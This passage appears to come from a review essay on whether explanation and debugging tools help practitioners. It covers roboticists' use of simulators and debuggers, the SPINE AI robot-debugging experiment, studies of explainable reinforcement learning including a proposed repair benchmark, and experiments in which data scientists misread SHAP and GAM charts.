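A simulator provides the missing feedback by calculating new sensor readings after every action. All the participants knew of the theoretical benefits of simulation, but few used it for testing, and five thought it was not realistic enough. The chief technology officer of one startup called simulation the best way to test certain modules, but said the company tested them in the real world. Only one participant, who worked on autonomous vehicles, used simulation to some extent for automated tests.

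The follow-up survey found wider use of simulation for testing than the interviews did, and much of the difference comes from how testing was defined. Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2021) report in *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* that 69 of the 82 robotics developers they surveyed in November 2019 (84%) had used simulation for testing. The survey defined testing as any attempt to find errors by executing code, by hand or automatically, at any stage of development. In the interviews, the researchers did not count manual use of simulation early in development, although some participants did use it that way. One created artificial scenarios while working on an algorithm, and another's team developed software in simulation before the hardware was ready.

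The survey also asked what developers had ever used simulation for, which doesn't show whether they rely on it now. All 82 people who completed the survey had used a simulator, but another 69 started it without finishing. People who never use simulators may have been more likely to quit.

The two studies' findings are more consistent on automated tests. Of the 69 developers who had used simulation for testing, 42 had tried to automate the tests, and 33 of those ran into difficulties. In the survey by García and colleagues, 88% of respondents often or always ran real-world experiments, and 79% often or always did testing and simulation. Most roboticists probably use simulators but don't trust them enough to skip field tests.

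The developers gave Afzal and colleagues several reasons for limiting their use of simulation:

- Simulators leave out parts of the real world. One developer's vehicle model had no model of the tyres, so it cornered unrealistically at higher speeds.
- Two runs from the same starting point can end differently. If a fault disappears after a change to the code, the developer can't be sure that the change fixed it.
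- Simulation takes a lot of computing power and time to set up. One developer found it impractically slow with several cameras at full resolution, and also had to attach a physical display to a server before the simulator would run properly.

Of the 28 developers who had decided against simulation for a particular project, 15 mentioned a lack of time or resources and 15 a lack of realism.

These obstacles would also affect explanation methods that rerun an agent many times. Horovicz's method for language-model agents needs about 130 runs to explain one response with eight tools. If a robotics team used a similar method and each run were a ten-minute field test, one explanation would take almost 22 hours. Running the tests in simulation could be faster, but would explain the simulated robot's behaviour. Methods that only rerun a policy network on a recorded input need no further field tests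 or simulation.

### Which tools roboticists name

An older survey, *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017), had 61 complete responses from January 2015, 86% of them from university researchers and only 7% from industry. When asked which debugging tools they used, 17 respondents named gdb, which can pause a program and show the values of its variables. Fourteen named print statements, which write out values as a program runs, and 12 named Valgrind, which finds memory errors. Only one named rviz, which draws the robot's sensor readings and its estimate of its surroundings in 3D.

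But when respondents were asked which tools they used to monitor a running robot, 22 named rviz, more than named any other tool. Many of them were therefore looking at what the robot had sensed, but didn't think of it as debugging. A survey with questions only about debugging tools would have missed almost all of this use, and could miss the use of explanation tools in the same way.

No newer survey seems to repeat these counts, though some later studies are partly comparable. In García and colleagues' survey, 20% of respondents named rosbag as a tool for real-world experiments, and 36% named the simulator Gazebo for testing and simulation. About 61% of the respondents worked in industry. *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists* (Ikeda and Szafir, 2022) covers a smaller sample of 24 university roboticists. Twenty reported debugging with print statements, and only three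 used the plugins of rqt, a ROS toolkit with a graphical interface that can also replay recordings.

*Debugging robots*, a field report from the German research organization Fraunhofer, suggests why dedicated debugging tools have not caught on. Few exist, and developers are sceptical of adding another because they already have to watch a visualization tool, a simulator and a console at the same time. Fraunhofer's researchers built a prototype that shows sensor data inside the simulation. In a test with 16 people, it led to better performance than rviz and rqt and was easier to use. Even so, the experienced users in particular preferred to read data from the console, because of bad experiences with the visualization tools they knew. Those experiences could make them reluctant to try an explanation tool as well.

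### One symptom, many causes

When a robot misbehaves, the policy that chose the action is only one possible cause. In the 2015 survey, respondents rated hardware as the most frequent cause of failure. One respondent described a robot that picked up an object, registered its hand as empty, and tried again or abandoned the task. The cause could be a sensor that failed to trigger, noise in its readings, or a mistake in the logic that handled them. In another case, a timing mismatch left a planner using outdated data. The developer found the problem by reading several log files in parallel and comparing the data one component had sent with the data another had used.

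The environment can also disrupt a robot's hardware. The startup technology chief told Afzal and colleagues about a robot whose hardware began to malfunction at −30 °C and produced unexpected sensor data. Such data can lead a sound algorithm to make poor decisions. Other participants found that software and hardware that worked separately often failed when combined. Chur and colleagues add that nodes run concurrently and update at different rates, so one component's behaviour depends on what others are doing at the time. They also note that middleware, the software that connects the components, adds further complications.

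A robot arm with a learned policy might keep closing its gripper just beside a cup. Someone may have knocked the camera out of position, the images may arrive late, the gripper may be worn, or the policy may be poor. A saliency map that highlighted the cup would be consistent with all four causes. It might make some policy errors a less likely explanation, such as the network focusing on the table, but the engineer would still have to check the camera, the timing and the gripper, because the map explains only the policy.

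An engineer can check the other possible causes with simpler methods. Comparing the recorded camera image with the cup's measured position would reveal a misaligned camera, and timestamps would reveal a delay. The engineer may find the fault this way, and examining the policy makes more sense if these checks turn up nothing. Robotics companies therefore have a reason to start with logs even when they have the policy's weights.

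### An AI system that debugs robots

Much of this checking is routine, and language models can now do some of it. *SPINE* (Ham, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI debugging system on two robots, the DOBOT X-Trainer and the AgileX PiPER. A person controls each robot's two working arms by moving a second pair of arms. The researchers introduced software faults, hardware faults or both into working robots, using seven scenarios for the DOBOT and five for the PiPER. All but one scenario had two faults. In one, they unplugged a camera and also gave the software the wrong serial number for it, so restoring the picture required fixing both faults.

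SPINE runs within Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before the researchers introduce any faults, SPINE builds a profile of the working robot from documentation, code and facts the operator confirms. When the robot fails, four AI subagents examine the terminal output, the software settings, the visible hardware and the results of readiness checks. A main agent then edits the software or asks the operator to do one physical task, such as reconnecting a cable. SPINE counts the problem as solved only if the whole control system and the readiness checks pass after the latest repair.

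Robotics novices operated SPINE in three trials per scenario. In the comparison groups, seven people attempted each DOBOT scenario without SPINE, and nine attempted each PiPER scenario. The comparison groups had Claude Code with the same underlying model and reference material, but decided for themselves what to check. The experiment therefore compared two ways of working with AI and does not show how people would have done without AI.

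| | SPINE | Human operators with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| DOBOT: trials | 21 | 49 |
| DOBOT: average share of faults resolved | 100% | 76% |
| DOBOT: average time | 10 min 20 s | 14 min 51 s |
| PiPER: trials | 15 | 45 |
| PiPER: average share of faults resolved | 100% | 99% |
| PiPER: average time | 7 min 48 s | 12 min 30 s |

The human operators resolved every fault in the hardware-only scenarios, but in the DOBOT scenarios that involved software, they resolved between 36% and 71% of the faults on average. SPINE was slower in one DOBOT scenario, which combined a broken camera with a wrong serial number, but it repaired both faults every time.

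Ham and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of SPINE, running each DOBOT scenario once. The version without instructions for physical repairs resolved only 57% of the faults. It could not deal with a pressed emergency-stop button in 45 minutes, although all seven human operators had solved that problem. The version without the robot profile resolved 79%. Both versions repaired all the faults in the software-only scenarios, so SPINE's advantage there may have come from its procedure of diagnosing, repairing and checking again, but one trial per scenario is too few to be confident about this.

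The 36 SPINE trials covered only 12 scenarios, and even if the trials were independent, 36 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The researchers chose the faults, whereas a company would have to debug whatever broke. The reported times include failed attempts but not the work of building the profile. A person controlled the arms throughout, so a learned policy could not have caused any of the faults.

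Still, the experiment suggests that a language model will often be the first to read a robot's diagnostic output, while a person checks cables and reports what they see. An explanation tool would therefore have to produce results that a model can request and compare with logs and hardware checks. An engineer might never look at a saliency map directly. SPINE also tests each diagnosis by running the robot again, which would help catch explanations that sound convincing but are wrong.

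Robotics developers are already trying general AI tools, with mixed results. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (2026) surveyed teams in the European Rover Challenge, a robotics competition. It found that 78.8% of respondents used tools such as ChatGPT, including for debugging, and that respondents wanted more help diagnosing whole systems. The industrial robot developers in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) were neutral on average about how much Claude Code had helped. They found it useful for locating logic errors, but normally worked with graphical software and found its terminal interface unfriendly.

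### Has anyone asked roboticists about explanation tools?

Research on explanations in robotics has often focused on people who use robots or work near them. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) tested explanations on non-experts, who were best at finding the cause of a failure when an explanation covered both the robot's recent actions and its surroundings. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions that 100 online participants would want to ask household robots. Participants rated "why" questions second-lowest in average importance among the 12 categories. They cared more about how a robot would handle difficult situations and make sure its actions were correct. An engineer repairing the robot might rank the questions differently.

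Ikeda and Szafir came closer to asking engineers by studying 24 university roboticists. Each programmed a small mobile robot to find and approach a QR code, using either a two-dimensional display (rviz) or an augmented-reality headset. Eleven said the display helped them understand what the robot perceived. One discovered that the robot's estimate of its own movement was wrong and that the robot needed a restart. Eight asked to preview the robot's planned route or replay its past behaviour.

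These roboticists valued seeing the robot's internal information. But the robot navigated with conventional algorithms, so the displays showed maps, planned paths and detected objects, much as a trace viewer shows the steps of a language-model agent. Everyone had a visual tool, so we can't tell from the study how much better they did than they would have with print statements alone.

No published study seems to have asked robotics engineers directly whether they use tools that explain a learned policy, or why they don't, although interviews at Siemens about explainability included autonomous vehicles. In 2026, Claire Le Goues and Christopher Timperley, who worked on both Carnegie Mellon studies, were recruiting ROS developers for a new survey. Their *Call for Participants in a Research Study on ROS Developer Experiences* lists the survey's topics as information needs, gaps in tooling and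 the role of AI.

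## Whether explanations help developers repair reinforcement learning agents

Researchers have built many tools to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. A developer with a misbehaving agent needs to know whether one of these tools leads to a repair sooner than watching the agent, reading its code or retraining it, but most studies of the tools have not measured this.

### What the developer sees

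Rachum and colleagues plan to test explanation methods on several simple environments. In one, called Treasure Grid, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid. It earns 10 points for a large treasure and 1 for a small one, and loses 5 for entering a pit. If the agent keeps collecting small treasures and ignores a large one across the grid, a developer could investigate with at least four well-known methods.

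A saliency map of the agent's last move might highlight the square with the nearest small treasure. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) made such maps for video games by blurring one patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changed.

HIGHLIGHTS produces a short video of the agent's most important moments. It relies on $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. A state is important if the choice of action makes a big difference there:

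$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The developer would probably see the agent at the edge of a pit, where one wrong move leads to a much worse outcome, but not in an empty corner, where every move is about equally good.

Reward decomposition splits the same estimate into one term for each component $c$ of the reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Moving right might have an estimated value of 7, made up of 8 from the large treasure, 1 from small treasures and −2 from pits. The developer can compare these terms across actions to see the gains and losses the agent predicts for each. This takes more preparation than a saliency map because someone has to train a separate estimate for each term.

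VIPER turns the policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is there a pit to the right?" that ends in an action. In each round, the latest tree plays the game, the neural network labels the states the tree reached with the actions the network would have taken, and VIPER trains a new tree on all the examples so far. *MAVIPER* (2022) explains that VIPER gives more weight to states where a bad action would lose a lot of reward, using nearly the same gap as HIGHLIGHTS. After these rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) reports tests in which VIPER's trees earned perfect reward and were about a tenth the size of those from an earlier method. A developer can read such a tree from top to bottom, but on harder tasks a small tree may not copy the network well.

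### Ten developers who used explanations

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten practitioners who frequently used explanation methods for reinforcement learning. The practitioners worked on recommender systems, game agents, a wind farm, autonomous driving and reinforcement learning research. In half-hour video calls, the interviewers asked which methods they used and for what, what they thought of them and how they would improve them.

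The participants wanted to catch bad decisions, find the limitations of an agent or algorithm, and help end users decide when to trust the agent. One said engineers usually watch the agent and pick out decisions that look irrational. Another found it hard to tell whether a strange decision was a mistake or a clever move. Game creators who judge agents by watching them have the same difficulty. An explanation could help if it gave the agent's actual reason for the decision.

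Two participants described repairs that began with an explanation. One worked on a car that often collided with others in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the car was treating the roundabout as a junction and looking for traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another participant added a saliency map to an agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II* and found that the agent was focusing on useless background information. The developer suspected a misleading reward, changed the algorithm, and said that the change worked. These are the most direct reports of developers using explanations to repair agents, although nobody knows how long the repairs would have taken the same developers without explanations.

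The participants also had many complaints, which Wu and colleagues sorted into four pitfalls:

- *Simplism*: the explanation describes what the agent did without giving a useful reason. One participant had distilled a game agent into a decision tree and often got explanations like "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B." When the units did something sophisticated, the explanation was obviously wrong.
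- *Parochialism*: the method works in some situations and fails in others. One participant's method worked on the first level of a game but not more widely.
- *Subjectivism*: the explanation reflects what a person would have been thinking. One method attributed a car's acceleration to a traffic light that was about to turn green. The participant suspected that the road simply went downhill. The method had learned from explanations written by human observers.
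- *Formalism*: the explanation is too abstract. One participant had to explain how saliency maps worked every time they showed them to end users.

Wu and colleagues treat formalism mainly as a problem for end users. Empty or wrong explanations hindered the developers' own goals more than formalism did, and better presentation would not fix those explanations.

We can't learn from these interviews why other developers don't use explanation methods, because the researchers chose people who did. The study was also formative, and the team later built LangXRL, a tool designed to avoid the four pitfalls.

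Seven developers, four of them engineers, and seven end users took part in a test of the explanation method LangXRL. In a driving simulation, the researchers overrode the agent's decisions at ten moments and asked the developers to find abnormal behaviour. The developers found 87% of the altered decisions with LangXRL and 66% with an older explanation method. Correcting everything they reported with LangXRL raised the agent's success rate from 20.6% to 62.3%. However, many of these corrections only undid the researchers' own overrides, and the policy itself stayed the same, so the higher success rate doesn't show that the developers repaired the agent. The test also can't show how much better LangXRL was than watching a replay, because no developers looked for the bad decisions without explanations.

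### How researchers score explanations

Rachum and colleagues describe three common ways to evaluate explanations. Researchers ask people whether they feel they understand or trust the agent, measure how faithfully the explanation matches the model, or test whether people can predict what the agent will do. An explanation can do well on all three and still be of little help to a developer. For example, a developer could learn from an accurate explanation that the agent turns left at every junction, and correctly predict its next turn, without learning what to change.

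People's opinions of an explanation are an especially poor guide to whether it helps them repair an agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) criticizes researchers in the field for routinely leaving people out of evaluations, or asking participants only how confident they are or how well they understand.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared participants' opinions with their performance. The researchers trained agents to pursue four goals in *Ms. Pacman*: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They recruited 100 people online, showed them a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of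 the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People's accuracy did not correlate with their ratings of how easy an explanation was to use or how well they understood it. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People shown the forecast of rewards did better than chance, mainly because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from a minus sign.

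The participants were members of the public, and a developer would normally already know the agent's reward. Still, the best method was a video, which is close to what game studio developers already look at.

### Finding a flaw

Other experiments ask people to find something wrong with an agent, which is closer to debugging. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play *Space Invaders*. One could not see its own ship because the researchers had masked that part of the screen, but both earned similar scores. Sixty people without machine-learning expertise, about half of them undergraduates, watched a video of each agent and tried to identify the faulty one.

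Half of the participants then studied counterfactual images from a generative neural network. Each image showed how the screen would have to change for the agent to choose a different action. In the images for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, which suggested that the agent was ignoring the ship. The number who identified the faulty agent rose from 17 of 30 (57%) to 27 of 30 (90%). Nobody had named the exact flaw after watching the videos, but 60% did after seeing the explanations.

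The other 30 participants received counterfactuals from a simpler method that searched 25 million recorded frames for a similar situation with a different action. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%. The drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that the first group didn't improve just because they had a second try. Many in the second group found the images confusing because the closest frame was often very different from the original.

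The researchers tried several other flaws before choosing this one, and rejected many because people could easily spot them by watching the agent play. For instance, an agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half. The 90% figure therefore applies to a flaw that was hard to spot by watching. The participants also knew that one agent was faulty and chose the flaw from four options, whereas a developer may not know that there is a flaw or what it might be.

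Saliency maps can help people spot some hidden flaws too. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, people watched a normal agent and an overfit one play *Breakout*. Without the maps, 67.7% thought the overfit agent was paying attention to the ball. With them, 67.7% recognised that it was relying on extra "hint" pixels. But Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps and found the explanations often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which a developer would then have to test another way.

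People may miss an agent's fault even when an explanation shows it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 65 strategy-game players with no training in AI examined an agent's planned moves, its predictions, and its estimated chances of winning. This explanation contained ten bugs. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type, although the opponent's buildings could have produced only one. Participants who explored the explanation freely found 8% of the bugs on average, while those who followed a structured review, adapted from US Army debriefings, found 23%.

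Technically trained people did well with a method closer to software testing. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) asked seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course to write rules that the agent's predictions should obey, such as that a base can never regain health. In two-hour sessions that included a half-hour tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules, of which the researchers judged 98 sound and 12 worth investigating. The agent's own developers applied the same method to a game it had lost and found that 26,540 of its 103,520 predictions showed the enemy's top base gaining health.

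This is similar to EA's small tests for its goalkeeper, but it checks the agent's predictions as well as its behaviour. It requires an agent that plans ahead in terms people can read, and most neural-network policies don't. The developers suggested further training on situations where a base had low health, but did not report trying it. Khanna and colleagues point out that locating a fault may not be enough to fix it.

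### Measuring the repair

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) had people repair a *Super Mario Bros.* bot that failed at three points in a level. A user could pause the game, ask a question such as why the bot had not jumped, and get an answer in words. The user then edited the explanation to specify a better action and goal, and the system trained a correction in 5 to 30 seconds. Twelve of the 13 participants, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, got the bot through the level. Fixing the three bugs took them about 25 minutes on average.

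The researchers also tried to fix the bugs by changing the reward and training eight new bots, which took three to seven hours each. None of the eight overcame all three bugs. The interactive system was clearly a better way to repair this bot, but the explanations may not be the reason. Users could also tell the bot what to do and see the result within seconds, much like the EA designers who take over the controller. The study had no comparison group that used the same editing tools without the explanations.

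Rachum and colleagues designed their benchmark, EvalXRL, to separate these effects. They published the proposal in August 2026. For each combination of a fault and an explanation method, it would work as follows:

1. The researchers introduce a known fault into the agent's training code or environment.
2. A language model acts as the developer. It receives the source code, the agent's parameters and one explanation method, with documentation.
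3. The model can use the method as often as its budget allows, run experiments, retrain the agent and submit a repair.
4. A separate program that the model can't alter runs the repaired agent and measures its performance.

If $P_{\text{broken}}$, $P_{\text{post}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the performance of the broken agent, the repaired agent and an agent that never had the fault, the repair score is

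$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

where clipping turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. If the broken agent earns 10 points, the healthy one 50 and the repaired one 40, the score is 0.75. The researchers would repeat each combination at least six times.

The same language model would also attempt each repair without an explanation method. If it scores 0.70 on its own and 0.75 with reward decomposition, only the 0.05 difference counts toward the method. In another control, the model would receive a plain description of the fault. If it still can't repair the agent, the difficulty is in making the repair.

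Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to make a repair worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that did not cause the fault. They would use unclipped scores to detect this, since clipping hides any harm. They have reason to include a strong baseline, because in an earlier benchmark they cite, no explanation method helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than no explanation did. In some audits, tools that had scored well on their own also failed to help an investigating model.

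For ordinary software, *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) examines whether a diagnosis helps AI agents that repair code. One of these agents already runs the tests and revises its own hypotheses about the bug. More information does not always help such agents. Rachum and colleagues cite a study in which adding full execution traces improved repairs in only two of six setups.

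EvalXRL would at least test the repair on the agent that needed it. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) recommends this for language-model agents, because a fix that works on a stronger model can fail on the deployed one. But a language model may find a decision tree written as text more useful, and a highlighted image less useful, than a human developer would. Rachum and colleagues propose comparing the benchmark's verdicts with those of about 12 people, and regard it only as a filter until that is done. They published the design without results, and none seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

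### A short-sighted agent

One planned fault would make the Treasure Grid agent prefer small treasures by lowering its discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.3. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a future reward by $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so a reward $r$ that is $k$ steps away is worth $\gamma^k r$ now. Another planned fault clips rewards during training, so that a large treasure counts no more than a small one. Suppose the large treasure is six steps away, the small one is one step away, and the agent considers only the first treasure it will reach.

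| Agent | Value of the large treasure | Value of the small treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $10 \times 0.99^6 = 9.41$ | $1 \times 0.99 = 0.99$ |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | $10 \times 0.3^6 = 0.007$ | $1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$ |
| Rewards clipped to 1 | $1 \times 0.99^6 = 0.94$ | $1 \times 0.99 = 0.99$ |

The healthy agent heads for the large treasure, and both faulty agents take the small one. The short-sighted agent would choose the large treasure only if it were within two steps.

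A saliency map might highlight the small treasure for either faulty agent, and a decision tree might contain a rule to collect it. HIGHLIGHTS would probably show the short-sighted agent avoiding pits and picking up small treasures. It would tend to leave out moments when only a distant treasure was in reach, because the agent rates its options almost equally there. All three methods would confirm the behavior the developer had already seen, but would not show which fault caused it.

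Reward decomposition could distinguish the two faults. A developer who saw a value of 0.007 for a treasure worth 10 points six steps away could calculate the discount factor as $(0.007/10)^{1/6} \approx 0.3$. Even if the agent's estimate were 0.01 too high, the result would be about 0.35, still far below 0.99.

But the discount factor is also a single number in the training code, and 0.99 is a common choice. If an agent ignored distant rewards, an experienced developer would probably check it early, and a coding model could find it with one search. Rachum and colleagues argue that diagnosing their faults takes more than inspecting the code, which seems doubtful in this case. They also acknowledge that typical bugs of this kind probably appear in a leading language model's training data. The model might score close to 1 without any explanation, leaving almost no room for reward decomposition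 to raise the score.

Explanations could be more useful when the configuration is correct. In another planned test, an agent that controls the cooling of a data centre was trained on summer weather but has to work in winter. The code contains no mistake for a developer to find. An explanation might show that the agent responds badly to low outdoor temperatures, but a developer could also compare the temperatures in the logs with those in the training data.

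## How data scientists read and misread explanations

An explanation that reveals a real fault is useless if the person reading it doesn't notice the fault. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested how well data scientists read explanations. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, planted errors in a dataset, gave 11 data scientists an interpretability tool and watched them use it. They then surveyed 197 people about the same data. The models used a table of 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the study involved no agents.

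### How SHAP scores work

Five of the 11 participants used SHAP, a software package that gives each input feature a score for a single prediction. The score is a Shapley value, which Horovicz also calculates for an agent's tools. In SHAP, it is a feature's average gain over all the orders in which features can be added. The gain is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value is added to those already known.

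Suppose a model has two features, age and education. It outputs 10 when it knows neither, 14 with age alone, 12 with education alone and 20 with both. There are two orders in which to add the features:

| Order | Gain from age | Gain from education |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Education first | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 6 | 4 |

The scores add up to 10, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

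Suppose a model adds 4 points for age alone, 2 for education alone, and 10 when it has both. SHAP splits the extra 4 points equally, giving age a score of 6 and education a score of 4. A model that always added 6 for age and 4 for education would get identical scores, but removing age would lower its output by 6 points instead of 8.

The scores also can't show whether the prediction is right, because the calculation never uses the correct answer. If the correct answer were 5 instead of 20, age would still score 6 and education 4.

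The scores also don't show what causes what in the world. Marital status might get a high score because married people in the data earn more, but getting married would not necessarily raise anyone's pay. Some practitioners still want to know causes. One data scientist in Baghele (2021), *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, described using SHAP to find out "what is driving what".

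Even the meaning of "knows only age" depends on how SHAP fills in the missing features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways to do this. Suppose a model uses one education column and ignores a second column with the same information. If SHAP fills the gaps with values from the whole dataset, the ignored column scores zero. If it uses only values that fit the known features, either column reveals the other, so each gets half the credit.

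### How to read an additive model

The other six participants used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to read directly. It adds up one contribution per feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of a high income. Each $f_j$ is a curve that the software can plot. To read the curve for age, a data scientist finds an age on the horizontal axis and reads the score on the vertical axis. If the score is −0.5 at age 25 and 0.5 at age 45, the difference of 1 multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.7. Someone with a 20% chance at 25 would have about a 40% chance at 45 if nothing else changed.

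A GAM's curve is part of the model, while SHAP describes a separate model that may be too complex to read. The two models in the study were about equally accurate. But a GAM's curve still shows only what the model learned, including any errors in the data. The curve for age had a sharp spike at 38. Incomes don't jump at 38 and fall back at 39, so the spike should have made a careful reader suspicious.

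### What the 11 participants found

The researchers had planted the spike themselves. They based the planted problems on interviews with six data scientists about their daily work, where missing values were a common difficulty. Each participant received the data, a trained model, charts from one tool and a printed tutorial. After exploring these, they answered ten questions, six of them about the problems below.

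| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four crude groups | 3 of 11 |
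| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The last two rows are less informative about the tools, since the researchers more or less asked about these problems directly. The first four problems were faults in the data, and participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44. The marking was generous, because any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further counted as noticing, and the question had already directed the participant to the right feature.

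Even so, participants on average rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations 5.0. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on age, got a result that matched SHAP's, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the test used the same corrupted data, so the match wasn't evidence that the data were sound. Some participants also trusted SHAP because it was popular. One admitted not fully understanding the scores but assumed the tool showed them for a reason.

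The 11 participants all worked for one large technology company, and some were researchers or interns. They had little time to get to know an unfamiliar dataset, whereas data scientists on a real project might already know the data well when they open an explanation tool. Every participant had a tool, so the inquiry can't show whether they would have found more faults without one.

### A survey with scrambled charts

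For the survey, Kaur and colleagues recruited more widely, through company mailing lists and social media. About half of the 197 respondents saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. If respondents were checking the explanations against common sense, they should have found these charts suspicious.

Respondents who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they used the GAM. But they were about as confident in the explanations as other respondents, and rated the model about as ready for deployment. Across all groups, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral. One respondent with a scrambled SHAP chart wrote a plausible story about how education, marriage and race indicated a high income.

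Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the score axis represented in charts explaining single predictions, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought it showed the model's prediction or the person's actual income category. GAM users read values from the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding.

Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Those who felt they understood the charts also tended to read them better, but most of them were still overconfident, given how little they knew about the scores.

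### Trusting too much and too little

Most participants in the inquiry relied too heavily on their tool, but two relied on theirs too little. One became sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, and eventually asked whether SHAP was an interpretability tool. The other complained that the GAM offered a visualisation without any interpretation.

Over-trust can look like successful adoption. A team might produce SHAP charts for every model, approve every model and never catch a fault. A survey would count the team as users, although the charts had only made them more confident. If a fault caused trouble after release, the team might reasonably conclude that the tool didn't work and stop using it. Under-trust keeps a team from benefiting from a tool that could have warned them. In both cases, people may blame the tool for a failure that came partly from how they read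 its output.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found both problems among 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP on *Titanic* passenger data. The novices built their analysis around the SHAP charts and often treated them as the truth. The experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted SHAP selectively. Several experts saw signs that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers and took this as a reason to distrust SHAP. Only two recognised that the charts were showing a fault in the data or model.

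Another expert couldn't tell whether a SHAP score of −0.86 was a slope. The score is a feature's contribution to one prediction, not the amount the output would change if the feature increased by one unit. The experts had read a tutorial but still had questions about the calculation.

Some of the experts' reluctance was sensible, though. One preferred to plot the distribution of ages because that simpler chart could answer the question more directly. Reluctance is a failure of trust when experts dismiss a sound tool, but not when they choose a quicker method that works.

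The novices averaged 80.9% correct on ten questions about the model and the experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such small groups. The terms "novice" and "expert" are also relative, since the researchers assigned them mainly by a test of AI knowledge and all the participants were between 21 and 30.

Baghele's study at ING Bank largely repeated the 2020 inquiry, with ten data scientists and data on home-equity loans. Nine noticed the spike that Baghele had planted by filling in missing values, compared with four of the 11 in the original. But only one noticed the duplicate categories, one noticed the arbitrary categories, and two noticed the redundant features. Nobody cited a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it, and their willingness to deploy the model averaged 2.85 out of 7.

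Baghele reports that under-use was more common than over-reliance, the reverse of the Microsoft result. Part of the difference comes from definitions. One ING participant called the spike interesting, didn't investigate it and answered 7 for both confidence ratings. Baghele counts this as under-use, while Kaur and colleagues count a very similar reaction as over-reliance. The bankers' low willingness to deploy the model is better evidence that they were more cautious, although its poor accuracy made some of them reluctant. Four of the bankers wanted to ask business colleagues whether the explanations made sense, which the experiment didn't allow but a real project would.

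### Do people do better without the charts?

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the comparison group that the first study lacked. They recruited 119 machine-learning practitioners online and gave them the census data with two of the original errors. One group received ordinary code with no ready-made explanations. The others received static GAM or SHAP charts, or one of two interactive tools built on the same methods. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and model.

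| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59.2% | 19.7 min |
| GAM charts | 44.2% | 3.9 min |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 min |
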